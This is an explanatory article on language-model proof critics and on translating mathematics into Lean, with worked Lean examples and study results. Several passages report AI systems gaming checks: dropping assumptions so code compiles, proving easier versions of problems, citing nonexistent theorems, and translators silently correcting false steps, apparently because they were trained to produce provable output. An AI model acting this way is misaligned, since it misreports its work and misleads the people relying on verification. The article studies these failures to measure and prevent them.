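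One remedy is to give each reading a different focus. The best method that Huang and colleagues tested has the critic read the whole proof, then focus on each half, then on each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. An obvious mistake takes one reading to find, and only a proof that keeps passing gets all seven. Even so, GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, accepted fewer of the correct solutions with this method, 86% instead of 92%.

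### Checking the objections

The strict rule rejects correct proofs because it counts unfounded objections. OSVerify, a system developed at Stanford University, divides the work between two roles to filter out these objections first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a proposer that repeatedly splits the solution in two and looks for possible errors in the whole and in every part. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial. In their main experiments the validator ran 16 times on each proposed error, and the system rejected a proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one of them reached a chosen threshold.

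The idea is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Suppose a validator dismisses nine in ten unfounded objections and confirms nine in ten sound ones. In the example above, each reading would then produce a confirmed objection to 0.5% of correct proofs and 27% of wrong ones. Eight readings would reject about 4% of correct proofs instead of 34%, and still catch 92% of wrong ones.

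Convention partly determines which errors count as "substantial". Huang and colleagues examined 20 olympiad solutions that human graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine solutions and a minor issue in another nine, while its objections to the other two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A second check can therefore help weak critics more, while some of the apparent false rejections by strong critics are the graders' mistakes.

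### Writing, objecting and revising

In a critique-and-revise loop, one model writes a proof, a critic reports its faults, and the first model revises it until the critic accepts it or the system gives up. Huang and Yang used such a loop on the six problems of IMO 2025. The model wrote a solution and then tried to improve it, using a second computation budget. The critic then reported faults, and an optional step removed mistaken objections before the model revised the solution. If the model disagreed with an objection, it was instructed to make the text clearer. The system accepted a solution only after it passed the critic's check five times.

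The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models. MathArena had separately tested the same models by having each select the best of its own 32 attempts, and the selected attempts scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

False objections do less harm in a loop, because a correct proof that fails the check is revised instead of discarded, though revision can also damage it. Huang and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on the IMO 2025 problems and graded the results by hand. The model earned 13 of 42 points alone, 17 in a loop with 12 readings of the whole proof, and 22 in a loop with the method that examines smaller and smaller parts. On the fifth problem, however, its score fell from 6 to 4 in both loops. The better loop used more than seven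 times as much computation as the model alone.

A loop also gives wrong proofs many chances to pass. In the example with eight readings, a wrong draft has a 6% chance of acceptance. If the model submits 20 different wrong drafts, and the chances are independent, the critic has about a 70% chance of accepting at least one.

Researchers have also used these loops on open problems. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses a critic to judge each solution. Aletheia outputs the solution if it is correct, sends it to a reviser if it needs minor fixes, and starts over if it is critically flawed. It can also report that it has failed. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied Aletheia to 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's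 conjectures, and it solved four open questions without human help.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) introduced a similar system called Rethlas. Its writer keeps earlier attempts in memory, but a fresh critic checks each draft, receiving only the proof and its references. Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that a proof is accepted only if the critic's report lists no critical errors or gaps. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof on a question about algebraic groups whose general case was not in the literature. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct proof in 44 minutes.

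*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how reliable such a critic's acceptances are on research problems. The paper's system used GPT-5.5 to write 214 candidate proofs, and its critic accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields agreed that all 17 were correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs this critic accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about one time in 20.

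Long projects need a much lower error rate. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, built a proof from separate facts, each of which a critic had accepted. Liu reports that one run produced 3,157 facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of those 499 had a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be about 39%. Danus can withdraw a fact and everything that depends on it, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

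### What a critic can do that a proof assistant cannot

A proof assistant needs every step written in its formal language, but a language-model critic can read "the other case is similar" and consider whether it is. The critic can also examine a sketch or an unfinished draft and decide whether an omitted detail is routine or the hardest part of the problem. An and colleagues found that models often wrote "clearly" exactly where the proof was hard, so their system requires the writer to mark the key original steps for the critic.

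Research papers also rely on theorems from other papers. Lean can use such a theorem only if somebody has formalized it or added it as an axiom. A critic with access to the literature can look up the theorem and check whether its conditions hold. An and colleagues made this a separate stage after finding that many citations in research-level proofs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained errors. Some of the cited theorems didn't exist, and some sources didn't contain the claim they were cited for. The same stage compares the problem word for word with the original, because models had sometimes proved an easier version.

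A critic can accept a wrong citation even when the system must state every cited theorem in full. Rethlas had this rule, but the theorem that its proof about algebraic groups needed was in a copyrighted book. The system avoided quoting the book and cited a related theorem from a survey instead. The critic accepted the proof, but Liu found that the survey's theorem didn't include the assertion that the proof needed. That assertion was true and was in the book.

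A critic can also explain an error in the author's own terms. When Lean rejects a formal proof, someone still has to work out whether the fault is in the mathematics or in its translation. OSVerify, by contrast, found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years, and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. Nie and colleagues also used it to review 11 of OpenAI's preprints. It found a significant mistake in each, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

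### Why its errors are hard to bound

Researchers can estimate how often a critic errs by testing it on proofs that experts have graded. But the result is an average over those proofs, and the error rate may differ for proofs from another field or a stronger writer. Several known causes of error depend on who wrote the proof and how. The theorem about con-leche covers every proof that the kernel could receive, but there is no comparable theorem for a critic.

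A model that checks a proof may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. Shao and colleagues found that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer tended to call it correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. An and colleagues separated the two tasks so that the critic couldn't see the writer's reasoning, but a critic built on the same model still missed subtle errors. A different model may help, though it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

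Many reviews by strong models can agree and still be wrong. Before OSVerify found the mistake in the Manin constant proof, 12 rounds of checks with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had found nothing. OSVerify used the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so how it organized the search probably mattered more than the model's strength. However, Liu is one of OSVerify's developers, and such success stories can't reveal errors that OSVerify also missed.

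Wording can also influence the verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same factual question. When the incorrect answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose correctly 99% of the time. When the incorrect answer cited invented studies and institutions, its accuracy fell to 79%, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, was 51%. A warning about false authority raised the two models' accuracy to 91% and 75%. The test did not use proofs, but false citations are a known problem in proofs too, and a critic is unlikely to get a specific warning about every way a text might mislead it.

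Other errors arise when a critic silently fills in what the author left out. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution stated that a system was operational and had dispensers, then concluded that it was controlled. The problem included the rule connecting these facts, but the solution never cited it. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language models accepted it, apparently because the conclusion was plausible. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes the same weakness in checking olympiad proofs. One solution proved that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Another left out a case. In both, a critic accepted a step that human graders had rejected.

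A language model may notice an error in a proof without concluding that the proof fails. *QEDBENCH* reports that models treated proofs as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and could identify a fatal mistake yet still give generous credit for the rest of the proof.

Telling the critic to be stricter can make it reject valid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Despite this strictness, it also accepted 112 invalid proofs. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

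## How is ordinary mathematics translated into Lean?

Lean can check a textbook theorem only after somebody has translated the statement into Lean's language and written a formal proof of the translated statement. Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to do both tasks.

### Statements and proofs

A translation of a statement is faithful if it means the same as the original. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a complete translation. Lean must accept the code, the proof must have no gaps, the formal statement must match the original statement, and the formal proof must follow the original argument. Lean can check the first two requirements, but a person or a model has to judge the last two because Lean never receives the original.

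A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people sometimes write the statement and leave the proof to an AI system. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, mathematicians supplied the formal target statements.

A proof checker accepts any valid proof of a formal statement, even one that ignores the original argument. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 proofs written by a language model that its system had turned into valid formal proofs. Of the 50 originals, 21 were wrong. In 13 of these cases, the system had mostly ignored the text and found its own proof, and in the other eight it had skipped or corrected the mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore has a model judge the statement and the proof under separate prompts. The model compares the statements without seeing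 the formal proof, and assesses the formal proof without seeing the formal statement.

### One theorem, step by step

Suppose a textbook proves that if *n* is an odd integer, then *n*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. Since *n* is odd, *n* = 2*m* + 1 for some integer *m*, so *n*² = 4*m*(*m* + 1) + 1. Either *m* or *m* + 1 is even, so *m*(*m* + 1) is even and 4*m*(*m* + 1) is a multiple of 8.

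A system might begin by searching Mathlib for the concepts in the statement. It would find this definition of "odd", where `∃` means "there exists" and `α` stands for the number system that `n` belongs to:

```lean
def Odd (n : α) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m + 1
```

Models that don't search Mathlib often guess at names. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem on which three specialized translation models failed because they used names that Mathlib doesn't have, such as `Frac` and `QuotField`. The correct name was `FractionRing`.

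Next, a model drafts the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : n² % 8 = 1 := by sorry
```

Lean rejects this draft because it doesn't recognize the raised 2. The system passes the error message back to the model, which writes the power in Lean's notation:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry
```

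Lean accepts the new version, but it isn't faithful. The textbook theorem is about integers, while `ℕ` denotes the natural numbers and so excludes negative numbers such as −3. A second model, asked to compare the draft with the original, should notice this. The repair is to replace `ℕ` with `ℤ`, the integers:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry
```

Pu and colleagues give a real example from group theory. The theorem concerned a group *G*, a group *H* inside it, and a group *K* inside *H*. It assumed that *K* was "normal" in *H*, a property that depends on the surrounding group. The draft translation used `K.Normal`, which in Mathlib means normal in *G*. That assumption is stronger, so the formal theorem covered fewer cases than the original. A model found the discrepancy, a further search retrieved Mathlib's definition, and the next draft spelled out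 the condition for *H*. Their system allows three such rounds, and 31% of the translations it kept came from the second or third. Some projects also have people check the translations. In *MathAdv* (2026), a model and a human expert both check the meaning, and another expert then reviews the result.

With the statement settled, the system can turn the textbook proof into a sketch:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
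  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  have h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (m * (m + 1)) + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (m * (m + 1)) := by sorry
  sorry
```

The `obtain` line introduces the integer *m* with *n* = 2*m* + 1. Each `have` line states an intermediate claim from the textbook proof, and the final `sorry` stands for the step from these claims to the theorem. The system can now search for a proof of each part separately. The tactic `ring` proves the algebraic identity once 2*m* + 1 has replaced *n*, and Mathlib already has a theorem that *m*(*m* + 1) is even. Put together, the parts give a complete proof:

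```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  have h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (m * (m + 1)) + 1 := by rw [hm]; ring
  have h2 : Even (m * (m + 1)) := Int.even_mul_succ_self m
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h2
  rw [h1, hk]
  omega
```

The last three lines write *m*(*m* + 1) as *k* + *k*, substitute this into the goal, and leave the remaining arithmetic to `omega`.

Harder steps may need many attempts. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on two sets of 50 formal statements. They placed every attempted proof under the original statement, so a model couldn't succeed by changing the theorem. Each model made either 32 independent attempts or up to 32 successive ones, seeing Lean's response to each attempt before making the next. On competition problems, using the responses raised the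 success rate by 7.7 percentage points on average. On theorems that relied on definitions earlier in the same file, it lowered the rate by 1.4 points on average, which is less than one theorem in 50. The models differed widely, from a gain of 22 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to a loss of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Klingner and colleagues suspect that long error messages make some models lose track of what they have already tried.

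### The systems of 2022

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a general language model could translate mathematical statements without special training. The researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, a few examples of statements in both English and Isabelle's language, then asked it to translate a new one in a single attempt. It translated 38 of 150 competition problems perfectly.

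One olympiad problem that Codex translated correctly asks for a proof that no function *f* from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes `False`. On another problem, it needed to say that a function was linear and wrote `linear f`, as though Isabelle already had a definition with that name. After Wu and colleagues added an example that explained what a line is, Codex translated the problem correctly.

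Later that year, Jiang and colleagues turned to proofs, taking the formal statement as given. A person or a language model wrote an ordinary proof, Codex turned it into a formal sketch with gaps, and an automated prover tried to fill them. One problem was to show that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The written proof starts from the fact that (*a* − 5/28)² is never negative. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch listed these intermediate claims and left their proofs to the prover.

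On 244 competition problems, the prover solved 20.9% alone, 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs, and 38.9% with sketches based on a model's proofs. When Codex had to turn the human proofs into complete formal proofs instead of sketches, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.3%. At the time, then, it worked better to have the language model plan the proof and leave the details to other software.

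Neither method let the translating model correct its translations. Current systems usually run a language model in a loop with Lean and search tools. The model can look up definitions, read error messages and revise its translation until Lean accepts it or the system stops.

### Why repair can change the meaning

When a statement ends in `sorry`, Lean checks only that the notation is correct, that every name refers to something, and that the types fit together. It therefore accepts this false version of the theorem:

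```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry
```

The statement omits the assumption that *n* is odd, so it fails for *n* = 2. A repair loop could easily cause this omission. If the draft had contained `IsOdd n`, a name that Mathlib doesn't define, the model could look up the correct name or delete the assumption. Either change removes the error message, so a loop that stops as soon as the code compiles accepts either one. Deletion is often easier, particularly when Mathlib lacks the concept.

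*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each rated its match to the original at least 9 out of 10.

| | Compile | Compile and count as faithful | Compile but don't count as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
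| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, but 67 of the 149 additional statements that compiled didn't count as faithful. When people reviewed the rejected translations from a version with more tools, they confirmed about four in five of the rejections, so the judging models were sometimes too strict.

When models used compiler feedback to repair their translations, 83% of runs that took one or two steps produced a faithful statement, compared with 12% of runs that took 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements need more steps, so this doesn't prove that repair itself caused the failures. Newer models also need less repair. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94% of the same statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96%. Few of the translations that GPT-5.2 rejected contained real errors.

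If the model can still edit the statement while proving it, the pressure to weaken it returns, because a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove. The instructions for the translation agent in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid this. If the agent can't prove the faithful statement, it must leave the proof open and report the problem, since "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Jana and colleagues used training rewards with the same preference. An unfinished proof of the right statement earns 0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a finished proof of the wrong one.

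### Sage: repairing syntax and meaning together

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes Sage, a system that translates only statements and takes their meaning into account in its repair loop. To produce a draft, Sage prompts the same model four times, first to work out what the problem claims, then to separate its definitions, assumptions and conclusion, then to write these in Lean, and finally to tidy the result into a complete file.

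Working out the claim is hardest when the original is a question, since a theorem has to assert something. One test problem asks for the *n* that satisfies 4ⁿ = 64². If Sage has a written solution, it takes the answer from there and puts it in the theorem. Otherwise, it asserts that exactly one such number exists, which Lean writes as `∃!`. The two versions look roughly like this:

```lean
theorem with_solution (n : ℕ) (h : 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2) : n = 6 := by sorry
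theorem without_solution : ∃! n : ℕ, 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2 := by sorry
```

A wrong guess at the answer would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. When Hirtz and colleagues used one prompt for the whole draft and supplied no solutions, 71% of the translations contained a guessed answer, even with the full repair loop. With Sage's four prompts, 2.7% did.

Lean then compiles the draft, while a prompt called the rater asks the model to look for missing, wrong or added parts. Another prompt, the corrector, gives the model both reports and asks it to revise the draft. The corrector's instructions put meaning before compilation, so the model may keep working on a faithful draft that has a syntax error but must not keep a draft that compiles with the wrong meaning. If a repair deleted the assumption that *n* is odd, the rater should report the omission, and the loop would continue even though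 Lean had accepted the code.

One early mistake can cause dozens of error messages, so the corrector receives only the first five and starts with the first. It also receives a list of failed attempts, which makes it less likely to switch back and forth between two bad versions. The rater can suggest its own draft, but Sage compiles it first and reports to the corrector whether Lean accepts it. The loop ends when the draft compiles and passes the rater, or after a fixed number of rounds.

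Hirtz and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 300 competition problems with written solutions. A separate model that was not used in the repairs also judged the results.

| Sage's draft after | Compiles | Compiles and passes the separate judge | Compiles and passes Sage's rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| Repair from compiler errors | 95.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
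| Repair from compiler errors and the rater | 96.0% | 77.3% | 93.7% |

The rater's own figure rose by 19 percentage points when its reports entered the loop, as expected, since the loop continues until the rater approves. The separate judge's figure rose by only 2.3 points, or seven problems, which could be chance. The evidence that the rater helps is stronger for problems without written solutions, where adding it raised the judge's figure from 42.7% to 50.3%. That may understate the benefit, because the judge tended to reject theorems that left the answer open, and Sage's theorems are meant to leave it open in this setting.

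The choice of model mattered more. On the problems with solutions, replacing the model inside Sage with a newer one of the same size raised the separate judge's figure from 77.3% to 85.7%.

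## How can a translation change the statement without anyone noticing?

A silent mistranslation is a formal statement that Lean accepts but that means something different from the original. The change is often as small as one symbol. If it makes the statement false, nobody can prove it, and an AI system may spend a long time trying. If it makes the statement too easy, Lean will accept a proof that does not establish the original theorem.

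### Missing assumptions

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set takes a largest value there. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) A translator could easily leave out "nonempty":

```lean
theorem attains_max (s : Set ℝ) (hs : IsCompact s) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f s) : ∃ x ∈ s, ∀ y ∈ s, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
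```

This is false for the empty set, which is compact but has no point where `f` could take a largest value. Adding the assumption `(hne : s.Nonempty)` fixes the statement. Textbooks often state the theorem for an interval from *a* to *b* and leave the assumption *a* ≤ *b* unstated. In Mathlib, the interval is empty if *b* < *a*. One translation in the study by Zhang and colleagues dropped an assumption *a* ≤ *b* and became false, yet most of the human reviewers accepted it.

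### The wrong kind of number

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so this version is false:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

A counterexample is 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version also assumes that `a`, `b` and `c` are not 0.

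The type of number also affects arithmetic. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. A formula can therefore look the same as the one in the textbook but give a different result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five sets of formal problems, found several statements whose meaning had changed because of subtraction.

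### Values for undefined expressions

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. It sets 1/0 and the sum of a divergent series to 0, and it gives a square matrix with no inverse the zero matrix as its "inverse". These conventions do no harm if the theorem's assumptions rule out the undefined cases, but authors often leave such assumptions unwritten.

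Zhang and colleagues give an example from an algebra textbook. The original says that if a nonempty set *G* of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, then *G* contains the identity matrix. The translation was roughly this:

```lean
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ)) (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
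```

The textbook assumes that every matrix in *G* has an inverse, but the Lean version omits this assumption, so *G* could be the set containing just the zero matrix. Zero times zero is zero, and Lean treats the inverse of the zero matrix as zero, so this *G* meets every condition without containing the identity. Three human reviewers rated the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

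Two Lean conventions can also combine to change a statement. *Maestro* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing formal proofs, reports a case from PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from a university competition. The problem is to prove that *f*(1/2) is irrational, where *f* is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and *f*(2/3) = 3/2. The formal version ended with `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies the function before it divides, so this means *f*(1)/2. The series for *f*(1) diverges, so Lean gives it the value 0, and the formal statement is that 0 is irrational. Writing `f (1/2)` instead fixes the error.

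### Quantifiers

Changing "there exists" to "for every", or swapping the order of the two, can make a statement false or trivial. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, discuss a problem that asks for a proof that some positive whole number *k* makes *k* · 2ⁿ + 1 composite for every positive *n*. In the faulty translation, "there exists" had become "for every". Here are the original, that mistake, and a second possible mistake:

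```lean
theorem original : ∃ k : ℕ, k > 0 ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → ¬ Nat.Prime (k * 2 ^ n + 1) := by sorry
theorem all_k    : ∀ k : ℕ, k > 0 → ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → ¬ Nat.Prime (k * 2 ^ n + 1) := by sorry
theorem swapped  : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → ∃ k : ℕ, k > 0 ∧ ¬ Nat.Prime (k * 2 ^ n + 1) := by sorry
```

The second is false, since *k* = 1 and *n* = 1 give the prime number 3. The third is true but much easier than the original, because *k* may now depend on *n*. If we choose *k* = 2ⁿ + 2, the expression equals (2ⁿ + 1)², which is never prime. A prover would find this proof quickly, and Lean would correctly accept it.

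### Contradictory assumptions and empty definitions

If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Another of Wang and colleagues' cases concerns a list of distinct numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The translation should have said that if *i* and *j* differ, then *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* differ. It used "and" instead of "if … then", and so claimed that *i* and *j* differ for every choice of the two, including when they are the same. A simplified version shows the damage:

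```lean
theorem anything (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ∀ i j : ℕ, i ≠ j ∧ a i ≠ a j) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  ((h 0 0).1 rfl).elim
```

The proof sets *i* and *j* to 0, so the assumption becomes 0 ≠ 0. A prover that finds such a contradiction can complete the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

Definitions can be empty too. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a set of graduate algebra problems, lists patterns that its developers check for because Lean has no reason to reject them. The conclusion may simply be `True`, an assumption may be `True`, or the central concept may have `True` as its definition. The Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, originally took a proof of about 250 pages. With an empty definition, one word is enough:

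```lean
def SolvableGroup (G : Type) [Group G] : Prop := True
theorem odd_order (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] (h : Odd (Nat.card G)) :
    SolvableGroup G := trivial
```

When the error is in a definition, the theorem looks right, and a reader has to open the definition to see the problem. A translator can also leave a definition as the placeholder `sorry`, which is why Hirtz and colleagues count the drafts that contain more than one `sorry`.

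Most of these changes are subtle. One textbook theorem used by Zhang and colleagues gives conditions for an analytic function *g* to have a logarithm, meaning an analytic function *G* with *g* = *e*ᴳ. The function *g* must never be 0, and it must map every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The translation required only that some shrinkable loop exist for each loop in the domain, without requiring it to be the image of the original loop under *g*. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the second condition had no effect. The resulting theorem is false because, on the plane without 0, the function *g*(*z*) = *z* is never 0 but has no logarithm.

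### A classification of 28 errors

Wang and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of original and formal statements and sorted the errors into 28 types.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical meaning | 15 | "For every" instead of "there exists"; least common multiple instead of greatest common divisor; one sequence instead of infinitely many |
| Conditions and conclusion | 11 | A missing assumption; a range from 0 to 99 instead of 1 to 100; a wrong conclusion |
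| Lean's conventions | 2 | Natural-number subtraction or division that cuts off the result; missing parentheses |

An error can fit several types. For example, replacing "if and only if" with "if" is both a logical mistake and a wrong conclusion. The classification prioritizes the nature of an error over its location, so this counts as a logical mistake.

To produce training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of these types into correct formal statements. Of the 70,832 altered statements, 80% compiled. The rest failed mainly because of outdated notation and clashes with names already in Mathlib, so the compiler was even less useful for catching changes of meaning than the 20% failure rate suggests. Missing assumptions were the most common error type in the final set, at 14%, but the set contains only errors that a model was able to insert, so it doesn't show which errors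 translators make most often.

### When the original is wrong

So far the original statement has been correct. A checker of reasoning also has to translate incorrect statements, because its purpose is to find them. Some systems translate each step of a solution into a small theorem, with the step's assumptions and its conclusion, and ask a prover to prove it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, distinguish three ways in which the translation can fail:

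- **Error induction:** a valid step becomes a false formal statement. For an integer *n*, the step "*n* − 1 + 1 = *n*" is valid, but with `n : ℕ` it fails at 0, because Lean computes 0 − 1 + 1 as 1.
- **Silent correction:** an invalid step becomes a true formal statement.
- **Semantic drift:** the translation means something else, though a valid step hasn't become false or an invalid one true. An extreme case would be a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1.

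Cornish and colleagues found a silent correction by Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. The step began with 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 51 where the correct value was 45. A simplified version looks like this:

```lean
theorem as_written    (x : ℝ) (h : (3 : ℝ) ^ x = 5) : (3 : ℝ) ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by sorry
theorem as_translated (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by sorry
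```

The first theorem is false, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 45. The second is true, because no natural number *x* satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. When the step contained the right value, Kimina correctly made *x* a real number.

Silent correction is the most harmful of these failures for a checker, because it hides the errors the checker is meant to find. Suppose a system checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. If the translator makes 2% of the 950 valid steps false, the system raises 19 false alarms, and a person can dismiss each one by reading the step. If the translator silently corrects 40% of the wrong steps, 20 errors can pass with a valid formal proof attached, and nothing prompts anyone to recheck them. The false acceptance rate could then reach 40% without any mistake by Lean, so a better kernel wouldn't help. A test that uses only correct mathematics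 can't detect the problem.

Someone who only wants a proof of the theorem may welcome such a correction, for instance if the textbook has a misprint, but in another application the same behaviour can be disastrous.

To measure how often translators silently correct errors, Cornish and colleagues collected 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as error-free and divided them into 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 then changed each step slightly to make it false. Three models judged that 97.8% of the changes had worked, and human annotators who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments 95.9% of the time. Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error. The prover fails to prove some true statements and can't detect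 semantic drift, so the method gives a minimum failure rate.

All four models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, one of the four, was best at keeping valid steps valid but had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder problem sets. The four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialized models learned to do this in training, because their developers wanted translations that a prover could prove.

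In a second test, a simple program altered the steps, mostly by changing numbers and operators. The share of Goedel's translations of the altered steps that could be proved rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems. The researchers think a strong model can detect and correct such crude errors more easily. Part of the rise may also come from changes that left a step true, such as "17 is odd" becoming "13 is odd".

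### How many translations that compile are wrong?

Zhang and colleagues used 227 textbook statements, 18 of which they later flagged as defective. In their full system, GPT-5.2 received Lean's error messages and could request a draft from a specialized model and search Mathlib and the web. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled, but only 131 of those also met the two judging models' criterion for meaning. Three human reviewers then read the 67 that compiled but failed the criterion.

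| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 29 |
| Compiled and met the criterion | 131 |
| Compiled and failed; most reviewers agreed it was wrong | 54 |
| Compiled and failed; most reviewers considered it faithful | 13 |

An expert also read a sample of 70 translations that had met the criterion and considered 67 faithful. If that share holds for all 131, about 60 of the 198 translations that compiled, or 30%, were wrong.

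The 30% is an estimate because it relies on people's imperfect judgments. On a slightly larger set of rejected translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time, and checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the study.

Specialized models did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 73 Kimina-Autoformalizer translations that compiled and judged 44 to be wrong. Many errors by the systems in this comparison were obvious once someone looked, such as a statement that was always true or an impossible assumption.

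Among the newest models' translations, GPT-5.2 rejected 25 by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5. The same review found real errors in only one of the 25 and three of the 29. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rates may be higher. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 may also have seen these public textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations.

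Opus 5.5 made a subtle error in translating a theorem that gave a formula for the number of different group structures on a set of *n* elements. When the Lean code compared two structures, it silently used the standard multiplication on the set for both, so it counted all structures as the same. The Lean theorem therefore stated that the formula always gives 1, which is false for *n* = 4.

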